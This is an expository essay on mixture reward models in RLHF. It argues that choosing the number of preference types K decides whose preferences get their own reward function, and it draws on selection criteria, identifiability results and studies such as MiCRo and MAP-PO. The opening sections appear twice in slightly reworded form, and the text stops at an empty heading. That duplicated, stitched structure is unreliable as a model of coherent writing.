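# Choosing the number of preference types in a reward model as a decision about whose preferences are represented

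## Preference types and the number K

A reward model is trained on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs by how much people would prefer them. Companies that build chatbots collect people's opinions on a sample of answers, fit a reward model to those opinions, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard RLHF uses one reward function for everybody.

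People disagree about what a good answer is, and some researchers now build reward models that sort people into preference types. A preference type is a group of people whom the model treats as sharing one reward function. The number of types a model allows is K, its granularity. A developer usually sets K to a small number before training, and that choice affects which people share a reward function.

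### From comparisons to scores

Most people find it hard to describe what makes an answer good but fairly easy to recognise a good one. Developers therefore show annotators a prompt with two responses and ask which is better, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). The reward model scores each response and must predict these choices from the scores.

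The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the canonical basis for a reward model. Write r(y) for the score of response y. The probability that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ is then

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

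Suppose that 70% of the choices between two responses go to the first one. The best-fitting gap between their rewards is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is the right gap if every annotator picks the first response 70% of the time. But a single reward function would fit the same gap if 700 out of 1,000 annotators always picked the first response and the other 300 always picked the second, because the pooled percentages are identical. Standard practice assumes something close to the first case. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice as positing a universal preference and modelling disagreement as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that it treats human variation as "noise instead of signal".

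### One reward function for people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that in an idealised case, with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the pooled reward function ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Whether or not anyone intends it, fitting one reward function to many people therefore amounts to holding an election among them.

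This election does not account for how much is at stake for each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, most of the feedback favours other content, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little convenience, while low-income students may lose information about how to afford college. A rule that averaged everyone's benefit would keep the information about the grant, although Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

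Fitting one model to several people's choices can produce a compromise that none of them wanted. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues simulated two coffee drinkers, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot, and recorded their choices without noting who made them. The system fitted to the pooled choices served lukewarm coffee. Similarly, when one simulated annotator liked short sentences and another liked long ones, a language model tuned on their mixed choices wrote far more medium-length sentences than a model of either annotator did. When they instead simulated a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the tuned model wrote both. The compromise therefore came from fitting a one-person model to two people's choices. A compromise can still be a good result for a group. Halpern and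 colleagues note that Borda count favours the response to which no subgroup strongly objects, and that critics fault it for rewarding blandness.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences as the minority shrinks. GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with different preferences, and the model was trained on the mixture. With equal groups, the model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, the figure fell to 49%, no better than chance, and at ten to one it was 42%. Accuracy for the larger group stayed between 67% and 73% throughout. Simulated annotators are more consistent than real ones, so I would not apply the exact percentages to people, but the direction follows from pooling, which gives the larger group more weight.

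## Preference types and the number K

A reward model is trained on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs by how much people would prefer them. Companies that build chatbots collect people's opinions on a sample of answers, fit a reward model to those opinions, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard RLHF uses one reward function for everybody.

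People disagree about what a good answer is, so some researchers now build reward models that sort people into preference types. A preference type is a group of people whom the model treats as sharing one reward function. K, the model's granularity, is the number of types it allows. A developer usually sets K to a small number before training, and that choice affects which people share a reward function.

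### From comparisons to scores

Most people find it fairly easy to recognise a good answer but hard to write down what makes it good. Developers therefore show annotators a prompt with two responses and ask which is better, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). The reward model has to predict these choices from its scores.

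The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the canonical basis for a reward model. Write r(y) for the score of response y. The probability that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ is then

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

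If 70% of the choices between two responses go to the first one, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That gap is right if every annotator picks the first response seven times in ten. But a single reward function fits the same gap if 700 annotators out of 1,000 always pick the first response and the other 300 always pick the second, because the pooled percentages are identical. Standard practice assumes something close to the first case. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe it as positing a universal preference and modelling disagreement as noise. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that human variation is signal, and that fitting the average preference throws it away.

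### One reward function for people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in an idealised case with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the pooled reward function ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule known since the 18th century. Here a response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Fitting one reward function to many people therefore amounts to holding an election among them, even if nobody intended to.

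Training one reward model on everyone's feedback takes little account of how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, most of the feedback favours other content, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little convenience, while low-income students lose information they rely on to plan how to afford college. A rule that averaged everyone's benefit would keep the information about the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that such a rule can give influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

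A model fitted to pooled preferences can favour a compromise that nobody wanted. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two coffee drinkers, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot, and recorded their choices without noting who made them. The system fitted to the pooled choices served lukewarm coffee. They found the same pattern in text when one simulated annotator liked short sentences and another liked long ones. A language model tuned on their mixed choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either annotator did. When they instead simulated a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the tuned model wrote both. The compromise therefore came from fitting a one-person model to two people's choices. Compromise can still be a reasonable result. Halpern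 and colleagues note that Borda count favours the response to which no subgroup strongly objects, which is roughly what one wants from a committee, and that critics fault it for rewarding blandness.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately a single reward model predicts a minority group's preferences as that group shrinks. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences and trained the model on the mixture. With equal groups, the model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. Accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the first group outnumbered it by two to one, and to 42% at ten to one. Accuracy for the larger group stayed between 67% and 73% throughout. Most of the drop occurred by two to one, where the model did no better than chance for the minority. The simulated annotators had sharply different tastes,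 so the percentages may not apply to real people.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, proved that when a population is a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no reward function, however flexible, can remove. The bound on this error rises as the groups' choices diverge. Their proof relies only on the fact that the model makes the same prediction whoever is judging.

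### The mixture reward model

A mixture reward model has a reward function and a population share for each of K preference types. Each person belongs to one type, which is unobserved and has to be inferred from the person's choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens replacing a single reward function with a mixture to moving from a single-winner election to a multi-winner election.

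Suppose person i has made M comparisons, choosing y⁺ over y⁻ each time. Write r with subscript k for the reward function of type k, and α with subscript k for that type's share of the population. The shares add up to one. Training then maximises the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \prod_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r_k(y^{+}_{im}) - r_k(y^{-}_{im})\big)$$

In this expression, the logistic term is the Bradley-Terry probability of one choice by a person of type k. The product gives the probability of all that person's choices. The inner sum weights this probability by each type's share and adds the results over the K types, and the outer sum adds over the N people. With K=1, the expression reduces to the ordinary single reward model.

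In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) build the likelihood person by person in this way, though their users label a robot's movements good or bad instead of comparing two texts. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attach the type to each ranking rather than to each person, and their version also handles rankings of more than two responses. Chen and colleagues describe each person as a weighted blend of K prototypes, so nobody has to belong to only one type.

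### Expectation-maximisation

People's types and the reward functions are both unknown at first, but either would be easy to work out from the other. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the types and estimating the reward functions.

The algorithm starts from K rough reward functions and a guess at each type's share. It first guesses each person's type by computing how probable that person's choices are under each reward function, multiplying by the type's share, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. This guess can be unreliable when a person has made few choices. Suppose K=2, the shares are 70% and 30%, and an annotator's choices each have probability 0.3 under the first type's reward function and 0.8 under the second's. After one comparison, the products are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the second type gets a probability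 of 53%. After five such comparisons, it gets 98%.

The second step refits each type's reward function. Every person's comparisons count toward a type in proportion to the probability that the person belongs to it, so the annotator above now counts almost entirely toward the second type. Each type's new share is the average of these probabilities across the population. The algorithm then repeats both steps, starting with the improved reward functions, until little changes.

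Chakraborty and colleagues assign each person only to the best-fitting type. Kim and colleagues also let each person count slightly toward every other type, because a type that has only a few members at some stage may otherwise overfit to their labels.

K stays fixed throughout the cycle. The algorithm divides people among the K reward functions it received at the start and cannot add one for a group that fits none of them well. Li and colleagues call K a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses and that is not learned in training. A developer can run the cycle for several values of K and compare the results using a selection criterion, which is a numerical score for picking K. The choice can also rest on considerations outside the data. Kim and colleagues have the deployer set K to suit conditions such as the strictness of regulation, because each extra type means another robot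 controller to validate.

### MiCRo, an example from language models

MiCRo, the system of Shen and colleagues, starts from an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters, which stays unchanged. The researchers train K small scoring layers, or heads, on top of it, each serving as one reward function. Another small network, the router, uses the prompt to produce K weights, which replace the fixed population shares. The researchers fit the heads and router by gradient descent on the likelihood, without EM, and add a term that pushes the weights toward equality so that no head dominates the weighting. In a second stage, they tune the router on a few examples that state what the user wants.

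The training data came from two collections of rated responses, one with five rating dimensions and one with nine. The ratings were turned into pairwise choices, and the choices from different dimensions were mixed together without dimension labels. The reward model had five heads for the first collection and ten for the second.

Different heads specialized in different dimensions. On the nine-dimension collection, one head picked the clearer response in every test pair about clarity but the more creative response in only 33% of the pairs about creativity. Another head scored 28% on clarity and 90% on creativity, and a single reward model scored 47% and 68%. With the best head for each dimension, average accuracy was 92%, compared with 66% for the single model. Picking the best head after the fact inflates the accuracy of any ten-head system, but an ordinary ten-head ensemble reached only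 76%.

Shen and colleagues also varied K. On the nine-dimension data, accuracy was lower with one head or five, and it levelled off with more heads because the surplus heads tended to receive low weights. The researchers knew how many dimensions the data contained because they had assembled it themselves, whereas developers normally don't know this. MiCRo's types apply to comparisons rather than people, so a head that specialises in clarity does not represent a group of people, and one person's choices can draw on several heads. The experiment is good evidence that a mixture model can recover distinct standards from unlabelled choices, but weaker evidence that it can find communities of people.

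### A population of 1,000

Suppose that of 1,000 annotators, 700 hold preference A, 220 hold preference B and 80 hold preference C. A real algorithm might divide them differently, but suppose that fitting a mixture reward model to their choices gives the following results.

| K | Who shares a reward function | Population shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 1,000 together | 100% |
| 2 | The 700 with A; the 220 with B and the 80 with C together | 70%, 30% |
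| 3 | The 700 with A; the 220 with B; the 80 with C | 70%, 22%, 8% |

At K=2, the 80 people in the C group are in the same position within the merged type as a minority in the pooled model. If everyone in the B group prefers one response and everyone in the C group prefers another, 220 of the 300 people in the merged type choose B's response. A shared reward function fitted to that pair alone gives B's response a 73% chance of winning and ranks it first for all 300 people, including the 80 who prefer the other response.

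Moving from K=1 to K=2 can even leave the 80 worse off. Where A and C agree against B, 780 of the 1,000 people prefer C's response, so the pooled model at K=1 ranks it first, but the merged type at K=2 ranks it second. The 80 have a reward function determined by their own choices only at K=3, and how much it benefits them then depends on the combining rule, which turns the types' preferences into the system's behaviour.

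The 1,000 people and their choices are the same in every row of the table. Going from K=2 to K=3 could therefore be a finding about the population or a decision to recognise the 80. It is a finding if the choices fall so clearly into three clusters that K=2 is a mistake. If K=2 and K=3 are both adequate descriptions, one coarser than the other, somebody has to decide whether the difference between B and C matters enough to keep.

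## Whether the data contain a true number of types

Statisticians have devised many scores for deciding whether to divide data such as the choices of those 1,000 annotators into two groups or three. The scores often disagree, partly because they measure different things.

### Four selection criteria

The best log-likelihood that training can reach, written ln L here, cannot fall when a developer adds a type, because the larger model can always reproduce the smaller one. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) therefore add a penalty for complexity. For a model with p adjustable parameters and n observations,

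$$\text{AIC} = 2p - 2\ln L, \qquad \text{BIC} = p\ln n - 2\ln L$$

and lower values are better. AIC estimates which model would best predict fresh data from the same population. BIC approximates which of the candidate models is most probable given the data, if all of them were equally probable beforehand.

Suppose that each type in a simple model has 20 parameters, so a third type adds 21, counting its population share. The third type then has to raise ln L by more than 21 under AIC, and by more than about 73 under BIC with 1,000 annotators. If the actual gain is 50, AIC gives K=3 and BIC gives K=2. It is also unclear whether n, the sample size in BIC, should count annotators or comparisons. If each annotator made 50 comparisons, counting comparisons raises the BIC threshold to about 114. A small group adds little to ln L however distinct it is, so each threshold implies a minimum size for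 a recoverable group. Both criteria are awkward to apply to reward models built on large language models, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to how flexible such a model is.

The silhouette needs only a distance between people, such as the share of questions on which they answered differently. For person i, let a be the average distance to the other members of that person's group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The person's silhouette is

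$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The silhouette score approaches 1 for someone deep inside a well-separated group, is 0 for someone on the border, and is negative for someone closer to another group. A developer averages it over everyone and picks the number of groups, K, with the highest average. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (Hennig, 2021) describes such scores as a compromise between keeping groups homogeneous and keeping them apart. The silhouette is undefined at K=1 because there is no other group to compare with, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether there are any types at all.

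Held-out accuracy is the percentage of choices left out of training that a model predicts correctly. Comparing it across models with different numbers of types, K, shows which K predicts best.

### Realist and constructive aims

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for clustering. The realist aim is to discover a meaningful structure that is really there, such as the boundaries between biological species, while the constructive aim is to divide things up for a practical purpose. For example, a company can usefully split its customers into market segments even if there are no gaps between the segments.

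Hennig argues that even realist clustering requires a decision about what counts as real. The same crabs can be grouped by species or by sex, and both groupings are true. Sociologists can define social classes by ownership, occupation, education or patterns of contact, and their choice of variables determines which classes they can find. Hennig also constructs an artificial distribution from five bell curves, two of which share a centre. It has five components, four peaks and three dense regions, and each of these numbers is correct under some definition of a cluster. More data would not help choose between them, because Hennig already knows the distribution exactly.

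The prompts and responses in preference data affect which types emerge, just as a sociologist's choice of variables affects which groups emerge. If annotators mostly compare answers that differ in length, a mixture reward model will separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones. The same people might divide differently if they compared answers about politics.

Some groupings are still better than others. Hennig wants researchers to choose variables for their relevance to the question, not because they produce clusters the researcher would like to promote. Some distinctions are also very hard to avoid once the variables are fixed. But even specialists must decide how many clusters to use. Of the 42 datasets in Hennig's 2021 comparison, 12 had no known classes, and Hennig chose the number of clusters for these by judgment, using plots and knowledge of the subject.

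### Different types, identical data

A model is non-identifiable when two different sets of types would produce exactly the same data. This can happen even with a single question, since people who waver and camps with fixed preferences can produce the same pooled percentage. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility for an anonymous forced choice that splits 50/50, which is that nobody has a preference but the interface makes them choose. Collecting more anonymous answers does not help, because all three populations would still split 50/50. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous choices do not even reveal the average reward across users.

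Asking the same person twice helps distinguish people who waver, who contradict themselves half the time, from people with a fixed preference, who never do. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the amount of lasting disagreement in a population is proportional to how often two different people disagree minus how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. Letting people abstain then reveals how many had no preference.

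Even so, populations with the same amount of lasting disagreement can have different numbers of types. Suppose one population has two types, with half the people picking the first response 90% of the time and the other half picking it 10% of the time. Another has three types, with 32% always picking the first response, 32% always picking the second and 36% tossing a coin. In both populations, two people chosen at random disagree half the time, and one person chosen at random and asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time. If everyone answers three times, 73% of people in either population give the same answer throughout. The results differ only when people answer at least four times. With four answers, the share who give the same answer throughout is still similar, at 66% in the first population and 69% in the second.

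Li and colleagues, whose MoPLEx system fits mixtures to rankings, give an example with four responses. Half of a population ranks them A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. In an alternative population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. The types are different, but pairwise comparisons give the same percentages in both populations: A beats B half the time, C beats D half the time, and A and B always beat C and D. Rankings of three responses can't distinguish the populations either, because no set of three contains both disputed pairs, but rankings of all four can.

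Several values of K fit the data in this example. A population with all four of these rankings in equal shares would give the same pairwise percentages, so K=4 fits as well as K=2. K=1 fits almost perfectly if the single type likes A and B equally, and likes both far more than C and D.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved a general version, which Li and colleagues adapt. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the favourite from the whole set, then the favourite from what remains, and so on. A mixture of K such types is non-identifiable from rankings of length m when

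$$m \le 2K - 1$$

Two types therefore need rankings of at least four responses, three types at least six, and four types at least eight. An ordinary comparison ranks only two responses, which is too few even for two types.

The proof uses 2K types that disagree only about the value of one response and value all the others equally. For each type, the probability of a ranking depends only on that response's position, so m numbers describe the type. If 2K is greater than m, a mixture of some of the types gives exactly the same ranking probabilities as a mixture of the others.

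These are peculiar types, and the theorem guarantees only that some sets of types coincide. But Zhao and colleagues also proved that the types are generically identifiable when K is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) explains that the exceptions then have measure zero, so a randomly chosen set of types would almost surely be identifiable. The result covers up to six types with rankings of eight responses, but only one with pairs.

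Li and colleagues studied the problem with synthetic data. Each response was a list of K integers, and each type ranked responses by a different integer in the list. They trained a small language model with expectation-maximisation and checked how often it assigned a ranking to the right type. When each ranking covered only two responses, the model did about as well as random assignment at K=3 and K=4, even with 100,000 training examples. It could recover the types when the rankings were longer.

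The test gave the algorithm one ranking at a time, with nothing to link rankings by the same person. Many real datasets do record who made each comparison, which restores much of the information that pairs lose. In the four-response example, a developer could ask each person to compare A with B and also C with D. Everyone who picks A also picks C in the first population, but picks D in the second. Two linked comparisons per person are therefore enough to tell the populations apart, while no number of unlinked ones would be. This is a good reason to keep annotator identifiers and to collect many comparisons from each person, even if that means recruiting fewer people.

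For data that lack such links, Li and colleagues lengthen each ranking by having a language model write extra responses, which they place below the ones that people ranked. On pairwise data from 12 demographic profiles, their system assigned 57% of the rankings to the right profile, compared with less than 20% for earlier pairwise mixtures. The method assumes that people would have ranked the generated responses lower. Li and colleagues checked this on another dataset and found that over 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones.

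### Components of the wrong shape

Even with perfect knowledge of everyone's choices, a researcher would still have to decide which people belong in the same group. A mixture model does this by assuming a shape for each group. For example, a mixture of bell curves treats each group as one bell curve, and a mixture reward model assumes that choices within a type vary only as the Bradley-Terry formula allows. Real groups are unlikely to match such a shape exactly.

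Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied a Bayesian model that treats the number of components as unknown and computes a probability for each possible number. When the assumed shape of the components is right, the probability concentrates on the true number as data accumulate. They proved that, under mild conditions, if the shape is wrong by any amount, the probability of every finite number tends to zero, so the model keeps adding components as the data grow.

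Suppose that one real group has a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. A single bell curve fits it roughly, and with 50 observations nobody could see the difference. With 10,000 the misfit is obvious, and a combination of a narrow bell curve and a wide one fits better. With still more data, flaws appear in that fit too, and a third curve helps. No finite number of bell curves matches the group exactly, so any number will be rejected with enough data.

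Cai and colleagues simulated this with datasets of 50 to 10,000 points. When two bell curves generated the data, the model settled on two components. When two Laplace distributions generated the data, which have the sharper peak just described, the number of components kept increasing as the datasets grew. It also kept increasing when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. On gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types in a sample of 100 cells, then found more and more as the sample grew toward 3,008.

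The theorem assumes that the mixture is identifiable, so it applies to pairwise preferences only by analogy. But the mechanism is general, and BIC's penalty does not prevent it. Suppose a third type improves the log-likelihood by only 0.01 per person, because members of one type differ slightly from one another. With 1,000 people the total gain is 10, far below the threshold of 73 in the earlier example. With 100,000 people the gain is 1,000, but the threshold is only about 121. BIC would switch from K=2 to K=3 at around 10,000 people even though the population had not changed, so K would depend partly on the annotation budget.

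A developer can stop the growth in the inferred number of types by setting a maximum. Cai and colleagues show that the probability then typically concentrates on that maximum, so the inferred number is the one the developer chose. They also point to methods designed to tolerate a small misfit, and note that the inferred number may still be useful for a dataset of a given size. I think those methods are the right response, but someone has to set the tolerance. A difference small enough to ignore in one application may distinguish two groups of users in another.

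### Weak separation

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, knew the true number of types because they simulated the raters. They created 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise responses, one detailed responses, and one technical, formal responses. The raters made 971 comparisons and followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time.

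Gopinadh and colleagues then clustered the raters without using the group labels. They tried K from 2 to 6 and selected K=3 by silhouette score, which was only 0.199. The clusters matched the programmed groups moderately well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. They attribute the low silhouette score to how they represented each rater. The groups differed in style, but the representation used 384 numbers that mostly capture the meaning of the responses the rater preferred, plus one number for length.

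So a low silhouette does not rule out types, but it is also what one would expect from a population that varies smoothly and has none. Gopinadh and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had programmed the raters, but a developer working with real annotators can't.

### The Spanish annotators

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, faced a direct conflict between a criterion for selecting the number of annotator clusters, K, and the purpose of their system. Their method, MAP-PO, sorts annotators into clusters and trains one language model, or agent, per cluster to label tweets as that cluster would. The agents then vote on whether a tweet is sexist. They produce labels rather than reward scores, but choosing K works the same way as in a reward model.

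Mohammadi and colleagues described each of 348 annotators of English tweets and 390 annotators of Spanish tweets by three numbers: the share of tweets they labelled sexist (the YES rate), how often they agreed with the majority, and the entropy of their labels, which is highest for an even mix of YES and NO. For English, the silhouette peaked at 0.43 with K=3, and the three clusters had average YES rates of 22%, 44% and 64%.

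For Spanish, the silhouette score was higher at K=2 (0.465) than at K=3 (0.349), but the study used K=3. It also compared the values of K on other measures.

| Spanish annotators | K=2 | K=3 | K=4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.465 | 0.349 | 0.355 |
| Average distance of an annotator's YES rate from the cluster's mean | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.067 |
| Smallest gap between neighbouring clusters' mean YES rates | 0.188 | 0.204 | 0.024 |
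| Share of annotators in the smallest cluster | 19% | 17% | 14% |

The main reason for choosing K=3 was that K=2 put people with YES rates from 7% to 89% into one cluster. The agents were meant to keep these annotators apart, and one agent cannot imitate both someone who sees sexism almost nowhere and someone who sees it almost everywhere. The silhouette score did not reflect this problem because agreement and entropy accounted for most of the variation in the data. Entropy is also the same for an annotator who labels 20% of tweets sexist as for one who labels 80%, so it groups people with opposite leanings. With K=3, the YES rates within each cluster were closer together. K=4 barely changed the silhouette score and produced two clusters with nearly identical YES rates. K=3 also matched the design of the English system.

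I find the first reason convincing. It is constructive in Hennig's sense, since it starts from the agents' purpose. Matching the English system is convenient but is not evidence about Spanish annotators. The last row of the table counts it as a fault if the smallest cluster is small, which builds in a preference against small groups that is easy to miss.

The English result depended on similar decisions. When Mohammadi and colleagues dropped the YES rate and clustered on the other two numbers, the silhouette score was highest at K=2 in both languages. They kept the YES rate because the system needed a measure of which way each annotator leaned.

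Membership in the English clusters had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country, and the strongest association, with ethnicity, was weak. Sorting these annotators by demographics would have separated many people who label alike. But the clusters mainly reflect how readily annotators label a tweet sexist, so they could miss disagreements about which kinds of tweet are sexist. Each group of six annotators also labelled a different set of about 57 tweets, so some of the variation in YES rates may come from the tweets.

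### Whether held-out accuracy settles K

A sceptic could reply that developers can avoid these disputes. A reward model exists to predict preferences, so a developer should try several values of K and keep the one that best predicts choices left out of the training data. This is a good way to reject bad models, such as the single pooled model in the simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues. It was right 46.9% of the time, worse than a coin toss, while separate models for three clusters were right 67.9% of the time.

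However, accuracy is an average over people. Suppose that in the population of 1,000, adding a third type raises accuracy for the 80 people in the C group from 50% to 80%, but lowers it by three percentage points for everyone else because the algorithm now sometimes sorts them into the wrong type. Average accuracy over the 1,000 people falls by about 0.4 points, so K=2 has the higher average. If the three groups count equally, average accuracy rises by 8 points and K=3 does, even though the predictions are the same in both calculations. Counting groups equally also requires a list of groups, which the developer was hoping to get from the exercise.

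MAP-PO is a real example of an average hiding a failure. In one experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues tuned each Spanish agent only on the preferences of its own cluster. The agent for the cluster with the lowest YES rate then labelled nothing as sexist, and the agent for the cluster with the highest labelled almost everything as sexist. Their votes cancelled out, so the middle agent decided. Together, the agents scored 85.5 out of 100 for matching the majority label, the best result of any version of that system, but their average score for matching their own clusters fell from 76.5 to 56.7.

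What the developer holds out also matters. Holding out some choices by people who are already in the data tests whether the types describe those people. If the developer holds out whole people instead, the test is whether the system can match a new person to a type, which is harder with more types and only a few answers to go on. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Accuracy often levels off as types are added, as it did when Shen and colleagues added heads to MiCRo. Developers commonly choose the smallest number of types, K, whose accuracy is within some margin of the best. The margin penalizes extra types, and its size depends on whether it is worse to miss a real group or to invent one, which philosophers discuss as a question of inductive risk.

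### When the data do settle K

Some populations leave very little room for choice in the number of types. For example, 1,000 annotators might each answer 20 questions, with half picking the first response to each question with 90% probability and the other half picking the second with 90% probability. Fewer than one person in 100,000 would give answers that look more typical of the opposite type.

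Moving from K=1 to K=2 raises the log-likelihood by more than 6,000, while the gain needed to prefer K=2 is 21 under AIC and 73 under BIC. Held-out accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. Two people of the same type disagree on 18% of the questions and two people of different types disagree on 82%, which gives a silhouette of about 0.78. A third type would fit only chance variation. Here K=1 is a mistake, and a developer could not defend choosing it as a difference in values.

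Studies with known groups show the same thing on a smaller scale. Cai and colleagues simulated two bell curves that were far apart, and the model found two components and stayed at two. In a dataset that Li and colleagues built from 12 profiles, raising K above 12 did not significantly improve accuracy.

The number of types is harder to determine for the Spanish annotators, but the evidence still rules out some values of K. At K=5, two of the clusters had average YES rates within 0.018 of each other, so separate agents for them would have differed little. K=2 and K=3 both remained plausible, and Mohammadi and colleagues chose between them based on which annotators their system needed to distinguish.

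## How large a group must be to get its own type

Giving a small group its own type improves a model's fit only slightly, so the 80 people with preference C in the population of 1,000 might not get one. The size floor is the smallest population share at which a distinct group still gets its own type under a given method and dataset.

### Deriving the size floor

For simplicity, suppose the other 920 people form one majority whose reward function the developer has already fitted. The developer is deciding whether to add a type for a group with population share π. Each of the n annotators has made m comparisons. Let Δ be the average gain in fit per comparison, which is the rise in the natural log-probability (in nats) of a group member's choice when the model uses the group's own reward function instead of the majority's. The group has πn members, so the total gain is nπmΔ.

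The net gain is smaller, because the model has to infer who belongs to the group. In the mixture likelihood, a member's choices now carry the weight π and everyone else's carry the weight 1 − π. Both weights are below one, so they lower the log-likelihood. The average cost per person is

$$H(\pi) = -\pi \ln \pi - (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$$

A selection criterion therefore favours the new type if

$$n\big[\pi m \Delta - H(\pi)\big] > \text{penalty}$$

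The penalty for adding a type is p under AIC and (p/2) ln N under BIC, where p is the number of parameters the type adds and N is the sample size.

Suppose n = 1,000, m = 40, Δ = 0.25 and p = 101, which allows 100 parameters for the reward function and one for the population share. A group would have roughly this Δ if it disagreed with the majority on one comparison in seven and everyone chose the option their own side prefers 90% of the time. For the 80 people, the total gain is 800 nats and the cost of inferring membership is 279, so the net gain is 521. AIC requires 101, so the 80 get a type. They also get one under BIC if N counts the 1,000 annotators, because the requirement is then 349. If N counts the 40,000 comparisons, BIC requires 535, and they don't get a type because the net gain is 14 nats too small.

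The middle row of this table shows the smallest group size π that passes each test. The other rows show the smallest π with half as many and twice as many comparisons per annotator.

| Comparisons per annotator | AIC | BIC, N counts annotators | BIC, N counts comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.2% | 16% | 20% |
| 40 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| 80 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

The 80 people make up 8% of the population, so with 40 comparisons each, whether they get their own type depends on a bookkeeping convention in BIC. With 20 comparisons each, they get one only under AIC. Halving m halves the gain from recognising a group but does not reduce the loss from having to infer who is in it, so the minimum group size in the third column nearly triples.

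A developer can lower the floor by collecting more comparisons from each person or by choosing comparisons that groups are likely to disagree on, which raises Δ. Recruiting more people also lowers it, from 5.7% to about 1% with 10,000 annotators and 40 comparisons each.

### Which sample size BIC should use

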